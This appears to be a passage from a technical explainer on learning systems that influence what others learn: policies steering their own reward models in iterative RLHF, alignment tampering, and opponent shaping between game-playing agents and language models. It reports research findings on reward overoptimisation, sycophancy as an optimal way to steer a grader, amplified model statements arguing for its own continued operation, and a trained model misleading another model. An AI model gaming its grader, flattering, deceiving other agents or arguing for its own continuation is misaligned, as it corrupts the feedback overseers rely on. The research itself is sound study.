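Programmers can check whether their software works without relying on Cursor, which limits how much Cursor can gain by changing their standards. People who talk to a companion character have no comparable test, and the metric Meta uses to choose the next version rises directly as their habit of talking to the character grows stronger. Meta therefore has a stronger incentive to influence users, even though its gradient accounts for effects only one reply ahead.

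Neither company reports whether its models had lasting effects on users. Nie and colleagues describe well-being as one of the characters' purposes, and Meta screens conversations for safety and tests new versions for harmful replies. It also tracked whether the model became less preachy, followed the character's instructions better and refused fewer harmless requests. These checks all concern the replies, and the published results don't cover whether users became lonelier, spent less time with friends or found it harder to stop using the characters.

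Cursor could similarly test whether programmers check code less carefully after months of using Composer. In a controlled study, it could insert known mistakes into a small number of edits and compare the share that new and long-standing users catch. If long-standing users miss more, some edits stay in the codebase because users trust Composer, and the reward overstates the quality of those edits.

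## Reward models retrained on the outputs they grade

A reward model learns from judgements of particular replies, so its scores become less reliable as training makes the policy's replies less like those. Meta ran into this problem when its preference model lost much of its accuracy on the next batch of conversations. Iterative RLHF tries to solve it with repeated rounds in which the developer collects judgements of the current policy's replies, retrains the reward model on them and trains the policy against the new reward model.

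Here, the policy produces the data on which its reward model is next trained. The reward for a given reply can therefore change because the policy has changed, even if the people judging the reply keep the same standards. Developers can study this reaction more easily than users' reactions because they train the reward model themselves and can calculate how its scores depend on its training data.

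### How far retraining helps

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds of this cycle in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Overoptimisation means that training raises the reward model's score without raising the quality that the score should measure. The policy was Pythia-410M, a small open language model, and the reward models were smaller still. A fixed "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human labellers, so the researchers could compare the learned score with the true one throughout training.

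In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved far from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at the same distance, and the gap between the learned and gold scores had narrowed. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained under all the settings tested.

It worked best to train each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far, instead of only the latest batch or a sample, and to restart the policy from its original version in every round. A policy carried over from round to round overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, with an average gold score no higher than zero in the last two rounds.

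Pooling the data also limits how much any one version of the policy can affect its grader. If each round adds the same number of comparisons, the newest policy's replies make up a quarter of the data in the fourth round, compared with all of it if the developer keeps only the latest batch.

Wolf and colleagues connect their results to performative stability. A reward model is stable in this sense if optimising a policy against it, then retraining it on that policy's replies, produces the same reward model again. The guarantee that retraining converges when reactions are gentle doesn't apply here, because policy-gradient training can turn a small change in scores into a large change in replies.

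The gold model stayed fixed during the experiment, so the study shows what retraining achieves with consistent labels, but not what happens when the labellers react to the policy.

### The steering term

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, trace failures of this cycle to a term missing from the gradient. They treat the cycle as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy, with parameters $\theta$, is the leader. The reward model is the follower, and $\phi$ now stands for its parameters. (*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) has a different leader and follower: one policy answers and a second policy responds to that answer.)

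$L(\theta,\phi)$ is the reward model's error on replies from policy $\theta$, and $J(\theta,\phi)$ is the policy's expected score minus the usual penalty for drifting from its starting point. If the developer retrains the reward model fully, its parameters become

$$\phi^*(\theta) = \arg\min_\phi L(\theta,\phi).$$

A policy that takes this retraining into account maximises $F(\theta) = J(\theta,\phi^*(\theta))$. By the chain rule, its gradient is

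$$\nabla F(\theta) = \underbrace{\nabla_\theta J}_{\text{standard gradient}} + \underbrace{\Big(\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_\phi J}_{\text{steering term}}.$$

The steering term is the response term for an environment that consists of a reward model. (In games between learners, choosing a policy for its effect on what the other side learns goes by the name of opponent shaping.)

To calculate this term, a developer needs to know how the retrained parameters move when the policy changes. Gauthier and colleagues use influence functions, a tool from statistics. The influence function of a training example describes how the fitted parameters would move if that example counted for slightly more:

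$$I(y) = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\phi\, \ell(y).$$

Here $\ell(y)$ is the reward model's error on reply $y$. Its gradient gives the direction in which retraining on $y$ would push the parameters. The matrix $H$ is the curvature of the total error, which measures how firmly the rest of the data hold the parameters in place.

Making a reply more probable gives it more weight in the next training set, so its influence function also describes the policy's effect on the reward model. The full gradient then turns out to be an ordinary policy gradient with a modified reward:

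$$\tilde r(y) = r(y) + \bar g \cdot I(y),$$

where $\bar g$ is the gradient of the average score, over all the policy's replies, with respect to the reward model's parameters. The added part is the amount by which the policy's average score would change if reply $y$ counted for more in retraining.

### When accurate scores still mislead

Without the steering term, training can lead to what Gauthier and colleagues call alignment collapse. The policy exploits errors in the reward model, and retraining that model on the resulting replies keeps the problem going.

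Retraining a reward model on accurate labels can fail to fix its errors. Suppose the worth of a reply depends only on its length $y$, in hundreds of words, and equals $4y - y^2$, which is highest at 200 words. The reward model can't represent this curve because it only gives a fixed $w$ points per hundred words. The policy maximises $wy - 0.25y^2$, where $0.25y^2$ is the penalty for drifting. Retraining on replies of length $y$ sets $w$ to $4 - y$, which makes the score of those replies exactly right.

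The standard gradient treats $w$ as fixed, so its value is

$$w - 0.5y = 4 - 1.5y.$$

With small updates, the policy settles on replies of about 267 words. The reward model correctly scores these at 3.56 points, but it would score a 160-word reply at only 2.13 when its true value is 3.84. Retraining can't reveal this error because every reply in the new data has about 267 words.

The steering term is $-y$, because each extra hundred words lowers the points per hundred words by one. The full gradient is therefore $4 - 2.5y$, and the policy settles at 160 words, where it scores 3.2 after the penalty, compared with 1.78 at 267 words. Gauthier and colleagues prove that the standard method similarly overshoots the best output it could reach when the reward model is linear.

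### Foresighted policy optimisation

The training method that Gauthier and colleagues propose, foresighted policy optimisation, adds an estimate of the steering term to the reward. The exact term is too expensive to compute for a large model because it requires inverting the matrix $H$. They therefore leave out $H$, replace the average gradient $\bar g$ with the gradient of the reply's own score, and use the current reward model instead of a fully retrained one. If $U(y)$ is the reply's true worth and training minimises squared error, the correction becomes

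$$-\big(r(y) - U(y)\big)\,\|\nabla_\phi r(y)\|^2.$$

This lowers the reward of replies that are scored too high and raises the reward of those scored too low. The squared norm of the gradient measures how easily retraining can change the score.

Suppose the correction has a weight of 0.3 and the policy can give one of two replies. The first has a score of 0.9 but is worth only 0.4, and its squared gradient norm is 2. Its correction is $(0.4 - 0.9) \times 2 = -1$, which lowers its total to $0.9 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.6$. The second has a score of 0.7 and is worth 0.7, so its correction is zero and its total stays at 0.7. The second reply therefore has the higher total, whereas standard training would favor the first because it uses the score alone.

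The total of 0.6 is also a weighted average of the reward model's score (40%) and the true worth (60%). The simplified correction therefore works by mixing the true worth into the reward.

A reply's true worth is usually unknown, so Gauthier and colleagues also devised a version that estimates the error from the reward model's latest update. If that update lowered a reply's score, the old score was probably too high, and the method assumes the new score is still too high. This version needs no extra labels when choosing between replies.

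### Tests in a simulation and on a small language model

In the main simulation, each output is a point in ten-dimensional space, and its worth falls with distance from a target. The reward model is a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units, trained on the 50 most recent outputs. Over 4,000 rounds, the standard method approached the target and then drifted away, while the foresighted method settled at the target. However, the foresighted method had access to the true worth of each output.

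Another possible explanation for the collapse, based on further tests, is that the reward model is too small or has too little varied data. The standard method largely avoided the collapse when the reward model had 256 units per layer. The policy also got close to the target with the small reward model if that model kept training on all past outputs, although storing 500 outputs instead of 50 didn't reliably help.

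The same explanation could apply to the length example. If the reward model could represent $4y - y^2$ and had been trained on replies of many lengths, the standard gradient would also settle at 160 words. Wolf and colleagues' results support this, because larger reward models and pooled data both reduced overoptimisation without a steering term. Foresight may add little for a developer who can use these simpler remedies.

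The derivation also assumes that the reward model's error is strongly convex, which guarantees a single best set of parameters. This assumption was false at all 81 points where Gauthier and colleagues tested it in their simulation. Leaving out $H$ still barely changed the direction of the correction in most cases. But the simulated policy produces nearly identical outputs at any one time, so its average gradient is close to the gradient of any single output. The test therefore can't show whether one can safely replace the other in a language model that answers many different prompts.

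The language-model experiment used Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, trained on 500 prompts. At each step the model wrote eight short replies and learned to imitate the one with the highest total reward. This best-of-8 selection is a substitute for a policy gradient. Only the final layer of the reward model changed during training, and it changed in small steps instead of through the full retraining that the theory assumes.

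Another language model then compared the trained models' answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight with true preferences, against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.22% |
| Foresight without them, against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.63% |
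| Foresight with true preferences, against foresight without them | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.78% |

The 63.22% result doesn't isolate the benefit of foresight. That version used true preferences to correct the scores of all eight replies before choosing one, whereas standard training used them only to label the chosen reply. A fairer comparison would give standard training the same extra labels, for example by training its reward model on all eight replies.

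The "true preferences" in this experiment were also unusual: they were the probabilities that a frozen copy of the same Llama model assigned to each reply. The correction therefore favoured replies that the original model was likely to write, much like the usual penalty for drifting from that model. The training loop had no separate penalty of that kind. Gauthier and colleagues don't compare their trained models with the original, so some of the advantage may have come from changing the model less.

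Another part may have come from refusing to answer, because the judge was told to punish confident false statements. In five of the paper's ten examples, the model with true preferences gives no real answer. When asked which common vaccines permanently modify DNA, for instance, it says it can't provide information, while the standard model correctly answers that none do.

The version without true preferences is a better test of foresight, but its advantage is small. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. Both versions come from a single training run, so another run might give a different result.

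### Does foresight correct itself?

Gauthier and colleagues describe an optimal foresighted policy as naturally self-correcting. A simple argument supports this when training minimises squared error. Suppose the developer fully retrains the reward model on the current policy's replies, and the model includes an adjustable constant. Its average score on those replies must then equal their average label, because otherwise changing the constant would reduce the error. This gives

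$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_{\phi^*(\theta)}(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[U(y)\big].$$

Retraining removes any average error in the policy's favour, so a policy that accounts for retraining can't gain from replies that the reward model scores too high. It does best by producing replies that get good labels.

However, $U$ is whatever the labellers report. Suppose the reply worth 0.4 flatters them, so they rate it 1.0. The correction adds $0.3 \times 0.1 \times 2 = 0.06$ to its score of 0.9. Its lead over the honest reply grows from 0.2 to 0.26, so foresight makes the flattering reply more attractive. The correction pulls rewards towards the labels, which helps only if the labels are more accurate than the reward model's current scores.

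The theory also holds the labellers' standards fixed, so the steering term would miss any change in people's taste for flattery.

Even with honest labels, the argument about averages can fail. Because comparisons between replies determine only differences in score, and pooled data include replies from earlier policies, the reward model's average score on the current replies can be too high. A foresighted policy may then gain by raising it further. Gauthier and colleagues note that under their general formula, a reply earns a bonus if it pushes the reward model towards overrating that reply. In an appendix, they describe sycophancy as an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer its reward model this way. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that foresight corrects itself.

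The general term can also favour a bad reply because of its effect on the scores of other replies. With squared error, and leaving out $H$ as before, the term equals

$$-\big(r(y) - U(y)\big)\;\bar g \cdot \nabla_\phi r(y).$$

Suppose $\bar g \cdot \nabla_\phi r(y)$ is $-1$ for the reply worth 0.4. Lowering this reply's score would then raise the policy's average score. The term adds $0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.15$, which brings the reply's total to 1.05, above the honest reply's 0.7. The policy would gain by producing the overrated reply, because correcting its score in the reward model raises other scores.

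The simplified correction can't do this because a squared norm is never negative. Replacing the average gradient with the reply's own gradient therefore saves computation but also removes an incentive to influence the grader, which full foresight would include. At most, the experiments support this restricted correction. They don't show that a policy with full foresight would behave well.

### Alignment tampering

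The policy can also mislead its reward model without any incentive to do so. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) studies biases that spread because they occur in a policy's better replies. Labellers choose the better reply, but a comparison doesn't record why, so the reward model may learn to favour the bias as well as the quality.

To demonstrate this, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, to answer prompts containing "can you" with either a helpful, safe reply that kept mentioning AI or an unhelpful or harmful one that didn't. GPT-4.1 ranked four replies to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst of each four became a training pair for the reward model.

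In 41.21% of the pairs, only the preferred reply had the bias, and in 0.12% only the rejected reply did. A survey of 20 people gave similar figures, 36.05% and 1.31%. When two replies were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time, but the reward model trained on its rankings gave the higher score to the one with "AI" in 76.9% of such pairs.

Policy-gradient training then raised the share of biased replies from 19.4% to 100%. Only about a fifth of the dataset's prompts contain "can you", so the bias must have spread to prompts without the phrase. Selecting the highest-scoring of 16 replies, without further training, raised the share from 20% to 60%. It also amplified nine other biases, including sexism, promotion of brands such as Tesla, and statements in which the model argued for its own continued operation.

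Hahm and colleagues tested whether retraining would correct the problem. In each new round they collected comparisons of replies from the best policy so far, added them to the old data, retrained the reward model and restarted the policy from its original version. Pooling the data and restarting the policy were the choices that worked best for Wolf and colleagues. The table shows the percentage of each kind of pair in the pooled data.

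| Which reply has the bias | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the preferred one | 41.21 | 28.52 | 22.48 | 18.32 | 16.88 |
| Only the rejected one | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Both | 3.12 | 34.38 | 49.69 | 59.41 | 64.52 |
| Neither | 55.55 | 37.03 | 27.77 | 22.22 | 18.56 |

The bias grew as quickly in the second and third rounds as in the first. It grew more slowly in the fourth, and retraining largely suppressed it only in the fifth. Reply quality also improved more slowly in that round.

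The table shows why the correction took so long. After the first round, almost every new reply had the bias, so labellers rarely had an unbiased reply to choose. The dataset tripled over the five rounds, which diluted the misleading evidence, but the number of pairs that gave evidence against the bias, those in which only the rejected reply had it, stayed at about six.

Foresighted policy optimisation probably wouldn't solve this problem. Its correction depends on the difference between a reply's score and its label, and the biased replies are helpful, so they deserve high labels. The reward model's mistake would show up only on helpful replies that lack the bias, which this policy rarely writes.

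Three reward models designed to resist misleading patterns didn't solve the problem either. Two of them limited the bias to 59% and 67% of replies, but the replies improved much less. With the third, the replies improved a lot, but all of them showed the bias.

The experiment shows that this can happen, not that it is common. The researchers deliberately made the unbiased replies bad, and they leave open whether the same pattern arises in ordinary training. But a weak link between bias and quality can be enough. When the biased replies were only slightly better, choosing among 16 replies raised their share from 11.0% to 33.2%. When quality was about equal, the share didn't rise.

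The biased data can also affect a model that doesn't have this link. Hahm and colleagues used the data to train reward models for two ordinary language models. Policy-gradient training then raised the share of replies mentioning AI from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. A developer who reuses an old preference dataset could therefore pass on a bias from the model that wrote the replies.

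An independent reward model isn't enough to prevent this when the policy's more biased replies also tend to be better. When two replies were otherwise similar, four public reward models usually scored the one without "AI" higher. They still selected more biased replies from the engineered policy because its biased replies were better overall, as the covariance formula for flattery predicts.

A developer could instead add good replies from people or other models to the comparisons. Labellers could then choose helpful replies without the bias, which could teach the reward model to score the bias lower. This might work even if nobody had identified the bias, provided the added replies didn't share it. The policy would also have to learn to write such replies. The tests with independent reward models couldn't show whether it would, because they selected among the policy's replies without training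 it further.

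## Game opponents that are learning too

Unlike a retrained reward model, which changes only to fit its data, an opponent in a game changes to raise its own reward, which may lower the policy's reward. Two-player games are convenient for studying this reaction because the rules fix every payoff and researchers can run both learners.

### Circling in matching pennies

In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. Player 1 wins a point from player 2 if the coins match and loses one if they differ. The only Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies that neither player can improve on alone, is for both to choose heads or tails with equal probability.

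Let $x$ measure how far player 1 leans towards heads, from $-1$ (always tails) to 1 (always heads), and let $y$ do the same for player 2. Their average rewards are $xy$ and $-xy$. Each player's standard gradient treats the other's policy as fixed, so with step size $\alpha$ the updates are

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha y, \qquad y \leftarrow y - \alpha x.$$

Suppose player 1 starts with a lean of 0.4, player 2 starts with none, and $\alpha$ is 0.5.

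| Update | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1's lean | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.18 | −0.48 |
| Player 2's lean | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.55 | −0.60 | −0.51 |

Player 2 moves towards tails to avoid matches, player 1 follows, and player 2 then turns back, so the players circle the equilibrium. They also drift outwards, because each update multiplies $x^2 + y^2$ by $1+\alpha^2$. Very small steps slow the drift but don't bring the players closer to the equilibrium.

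*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) tested a repeated version in which players remember the previous round. In 50 runs with exact gradients, the plain learners never settled at the equilibrium and ended up with nearly deterministic policies, which are easy to exploit.

### Defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma that Foerster and colleagues used, the players' rewards (player 1's first) are:

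| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Player 1 defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Cooperating lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises the other player's by 2, so in a single round each player's gradient always points towards defection. Repeating the game makes cooperation possible, because players can reward it in later rounds. Tit-for-tat, for example, starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Two tit-for-tat players each earn −1 per round, while two players who always defect each earn −2. In both cases, neither player gains by switching strategy alone.

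A small model shows why plain learners usually reach the worse equilibrium. Suppose each player cooperates with probability $c$ after the other cooperated and $d$ after the other defected. If player 1 cooperates slightly more often, player 2's cooperation rate rises by $c_2 - d_2$ times as much. Player 1's long-run reward then changes in proportion to

$$2(c_2 - d_2) - 1.$$

Cooperation pays only if the opponent's gap between $c$ and $d$ exceeds one half. If both probabilities start at random, this happens one time in eight. Here are the updates for two identical players who start with a gap of 0.2 and use a step size of 0.2:

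| Update | $c$ | $d$ | Share of rounds with cooperation | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | −1.50 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.42 | −1.58 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.34 | −1.66 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.16 | −1.84 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −2.00 |

Either player could escape mutual defection by reciprocating more, since the opponent would then learn to cooperate. But this benefit comes from the opponent's later updates, which the standard gradient leaves out.

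### Looking one update ahead

The method that Foerster and colleagues proposed, learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), adds this benefit. Let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be the players' expected rewards and $\nabla_2$ the gradient with respect to player 2's parameters. If player 2 is a plain learner, its next parameters will be $\theta_2 + \alpha\nabla_2 V_2$. Player 1 puts these into its own expected reward and expands to first order:

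$$V_1(\theta_1,\ \theta_2 + \alpha\nabla_2 V_2) \approx V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2) + \alpha\,(\nabla_2 V_2)^\top \nabla_2 V_1.$$

Player 1's parameters affect both factors of the added product. LOLA holds $\nabla_2 V_1$ fixed and differentiates only the opponent's step, which is the part player 1 wants to influence. This gives the update direction

$$\underbrace{\nabla_1 V_1}_{\text{standard gradient}} + \underbrace{\alpha\,(\nabla_2 V_1)^\top\, \nabla_1 \nabla_2 V_2}_{\text{shaping term}}.$$

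The shaping term combines how much player 1 gains from a change in the opponent's parameters with how player 1's parameters affect the direction of that change. It is a response term that accounts for the opponent's next update, much like the steering term for a retrained reward model.

In matching pennies, player 1's shaping term is $-\alpha x$, which pulls player 1's lean back towards zero. Leaning towards heads may win points now, but the opponent learns to respond by playing tails. If both players use LOLA with the step sizes above, their distance from the equilibrium shrinks by about 10% per update, whereas it grows by about 12% for plain learners.

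In the small model of the prisoner's dilemma, the term raises $c$ and lowers $d$, because a wider gap between them makes the opponent's gradient more favourable to cooperation. From the same starting point, $c$ and $d$ move to 0.61 and 0.26, then to 0.67 and 0.14, then to 0.80 and 0.02. After the fourth update, each player copies the other's moves exactly. Whether they then cooperate depends on their opening moves, which the small model leaves out.

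Foerster and colleagues trained policies that included an opening move. Pairs of LOLA learners mostly learned something like tit-for-tat, and averaged −1.06 per round with exact gradients and −1.17 with gradients estimated from sampled games. Plain learners averaged −1.98 either way. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the researchers were surprised that LOLA had rediscovered tit-for-tat.

They also paired different kinds of learner. Second-order LOLA assumes that its opponent uses LOLA.

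| First player | Second player | First player's reward | Second player's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA | Plain | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| LOLA | Second-order LOLA | −1.14 | −1.17 |

LOLA earned more than the plain learner it shaped, but both did better than two plain learners playing each other.

LOLA requires the opponent's payoffs, learning rule and parameters. Foerster and colleagues tested a version that estimates the parameters from the opponent's moves. They used the Coin Game, where two players collect coins of two colours and a player loses points when the other takes a coin of its colour. LOLA learners with access to the parameters took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for those that had to estimate them.

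### Treating many games as one episode

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi et al., 2024) avoids differentiating through the opponent's update by treating a long series of games as a single episode. The learning-aware agent updates only at the end of the series, while a plain learner updates after each game.

The opponent's parameters can be treated as part of the hidden state, and its updates as transitions between states. The environment is then fixed as long as the opponent's learning rule stays the same. The ordinary policy gradient in this environment therefore includes the full incentive to influence what the opponent learns. The agent doesn't need to know the opponent's parameters or learning rule, but it needs a memory of earlier games to tell how the opponent is changing.

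Plain learners usually update on a batch of $B$ games played in parallel, so a move in one game affects how the opponent later plays in all of them. The gradient must account for this. It multiplies the gradient of each action's log-probability by

$$\frac{1}{B}\Big(\text{rewards in the rest of this game} \;+\; \text{rewards in all } B \text{ parallel series of later games}\Big)$$

and adds up the results. Suppose that $B$ is 100 and that one defection gains 1 point now but teaches the opponent to defect slightly more, which costs 0.02 points in each of the 100 series. The total loss is 2 points, so the defection was a mistake. A method that counted later rewards only in the same series would see a gain of 1 and a loss of 0.02, and would reinforce defection.

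Agents trained this way against plain learners learned to extort them. The plain learners came to cooperate on unfair terms that gave the agents a larger share of the reward. When Meulemans and colleagues then trained two extortionate agents against each other, both became cooperative, because an extortionate policy still rewards the other player for cooperating more.

Cooperation also emerged in groups that mixed learning-aware agents with plain learners, but in groups of only learning-aware agents, the agents continued to defect against each other. Learning-aware agents update only at the end of a long episode, so they could not observe each other learning during it. They needed plain learners in the group to discover that their behaviour affects what others learn.

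The same analysis explains why LOLA works. When LOLA looks only a few updates ahead, the imagined opponent stays close to the real one, which is also trying to shape its opponent's learning. When LOLA looks many updates ahead, the imagined opponent becomes a plain learner that gives in to extortion. Two LOLA learners that look this far ahead try to extort each other, and both end up with low rewards.

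Training over many games requires opponents that repeatedly start learning from scratch. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, call this unrealistic when interests conflict. They were criticising an earlier method, M-FOS, but learning-aware policy gradients have the same problem outside a simulator. Their alternative is to reward reciprocity. The agent keeps a running balance of how much the opponent has helped or harmed it, and earns extra reward for helping the opponent when the balance is positive or harming it when the balance is negative.

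### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, derive a similar form of reciprocity from two assumptions about the opponent. It learns to maximise its own reward, and it chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the reward it can expect after that action. The agent can then use an ordinary policy gradient with a modified advantage:

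$$A^*_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k\Big)A^2_t.$$

- $A^1_t$ is the agent's own advantage, which measures how much better the players' moves in round $t$ were for it than expected. An ordinary policy gradient uses only this term.
- The sum in brackets adds up the agent's past advantages, with more weight on recent rounds. It is positive if the interaction has gone well for the agent.
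- $A^2_t$ is the opponent's advantage in round $t$, which is positive if the current moves are good for the opponent.
- $\beta$ is how strongly the opponent's choices depend on reward, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

The added product favours actions that help the opponent when the agent's past advantages add up to a positive number, and actions that harm the opponent when the sum is negative. Suppose cooperating gives the agent an advantage of −1 and the opponent an advantage of +2, and $\beta\gamma$ is 0.9. If the agent's past advantages add up to +1, cooperating has a modified advantage of $-1 + 0.9 \times 1 \times 2 = 0.8$, so training makes it more likely. If they add up to −1, the modified advantage is −2.8, so training makes cooperating less likely.

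Past advantages appear in the formula because the agent benefits when the opponent repeats moves that were good for the agent. By the second assumption, the opponent will choose such a move more often if more reward follows it. The agent can provide that reward by treating the opponent well in later rounds. Each of the agent's actions therefore gets credit for rewarding the opponent's earlier moves that were good for the agent.

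If the opponent's behaviour doesn't depend on reward, the correct $\beta$ is zero, and rewarding or punishing the opponent can only lower the agent's score. Duque and colleagues also prove that the added term vanishes at any Nash equilibrium. They present this as a form of stability, but mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, so the term doesn't push two agents that always defect towards cooperation.

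Advantage Alignment has worked in more complex settings than LOLA has. One is Commons Harvest, a simulation in which seven agents pick apples that regrow only when other apples remain nearby. When agents that overharvest filled two of the seven places, the best of ten Advantage Alignment runs scored 1.63 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.94 for a standard policy-gradient method. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, apply a version with one added term per opponent to simulated companies and investors facing climate risk. Their agents produced more total wealth than agents trained with the standard method, although the researchers first had to make spending on climate mitigation 70 times as effective to turn the simulation into a social dilemma.

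### Shaping between language models

In 2025 two groups tested whether language models can shape each other's learning. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) used two copies of Gemma-2-2b, a small open-weight model from Google. One copy, a plain learner, updated after every 20-round game. The other, the shaper, saw running totals of both players' past moves and updated only after every five games, so its episode covered several of the opponent's updates, as in the learning-aware method.

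| Game | Two plain learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each on average | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper first cooperated less, then held its cooperation steady to keep the opponent cooperating, and finally lowered it again. The opponent ended with far less than the 1 point per round it would have scored from mutual defection. It may have kept cooperating because its policy had become almost deterministic, so it rarely tried defecting and had little chance to learn that defecting would score more. The $p(1-p)$ factor in the logistic policy from the flattery example similarly slows learning when $p$ is near 0 or 1.

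Garcia Segura and colleagues repeated the experiment with opponents that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. The shapers exploited all of them, and stopped cooperating sooner with the more cooperative ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, opponents that started at 75%, 50% and 25% earned 0.01, 0.04 and 0.07 points, but the margins of error overlap, so these results don't show that initial cooperativeness affected the final reward. In chicken, where two players drive at each other and each prefers that the other swerve, the difference is clearer but still small. Opponents initially most inclined to swerve earned 1.00 points, and those least inclined earned 1.05.

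Shaping helped both players in the stag hunt, where they do best by hunting a stag together but can each settle for a hare alone. Plain learners usually settled for hares, whereas the shaper led its opponent to hunt stags. The shaper was still maximising its own reward, but it had nothing to gain in this game by exploiting its partner. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper taught its opponent to cooperate only after the researchers changed the shaper's payoffs to make mutual cooperation its best outcome.

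In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) wanted agents that cooperate without being exploited. They first showed that ordinary policy-gradient training made models from several families greedy in three games. In one, Trust-and-Split, two players divide coins over several rounds. Each holds a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. The players exchange messages before each proposes a split. Both do best over time if they are honest and let the winner take the coins.

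They then trained Qwen-2.5-7B with Advantage Alignment and paired it with greedy agents and with unconditional cooperators they had trained to maximise the players' combined reward.

| First player | Second player | First player's reward | Second player's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | Cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
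| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The agents lost little to greedy players. In this game too, they exploited unconditional cooperators, who earned about 13 points less against the agents than with each other.

A further test compared fixed opponents, which were not learning. A model trained against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model running with low reasoning effort, learned to mislead it, for example by insisting that scissors beat rock. Ordinary training was enough to exploit GPT-OSS-120B because it reacted only within an episode. Against a fixed agent trained with Advantage Alignment, the same kind of training led to cooperation, because cooperating was the best response to an agent that retaliates.

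However, two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3, broke down. Training also requires the other player's advantages, which a developer has when it trains both players but would not normally have for a competitor's agent.

### When both sides shape

When LOLA learners face each other, each wrongly assumes that the other is a plain learner. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) describes this as arrogance, because each learner expects to shape the other without having to adapt in return. A learner could instead assume that its opponent uses LOLA, then that it uses second-order LOLA, and so on, but this sequence may not converge. In one simple game, the mismatch between the players' assumptions and their actual updates fell from 0.08 to 0.000002 by the sixth order when the assumed learning rate was 0.1, but grew from 128 to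 131,072 when the rate was 1.

Willi and colleagues trained neural networks to find pairs of updates in which each player correctly anticipates the other's update. These learners earned nearly the best total reward in the prisoner's dilemma, but they didn't learn tit-for-tat. Correctly anticipating the other player's update therefore doesn't guarantee a policy that resists exploitation.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, dropped explicit assumptions about how the opponent learns and trained agents against a varied mix of fixed policies and other learners. To do well, the agents had to work out during a game whom they were facing and adapt. This adaptation made them open to extortion, even when their parameters were frozen. Two agents that had learned to extort such an adaptive player then pushed each other towards cooperation.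 When agents could see who their opponent was, or trained only against each other, they defected. Language models also adapt within a conversation, so freezing a model's parameters may not protect it from shaping.

The training mix matters for the same reason in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* by Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026). They trained a neural network to choose an agent's policy updates from the agent's own experience, with 40% of its initial training against plain learners and 40% against copies of itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent got a plain learner to cooperate in 92.9% of rounds while cooperating in only 16.4% itself. When it played a copy of itself, both sides eventually cooperated in 99.8% of rounds. When Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with the agent's final policy fixed from the start, the plain learner cooperated in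 only 14.1% of rounds. The exploitation therefore depended on how the agent changed its policy over time, not just on its final policy.

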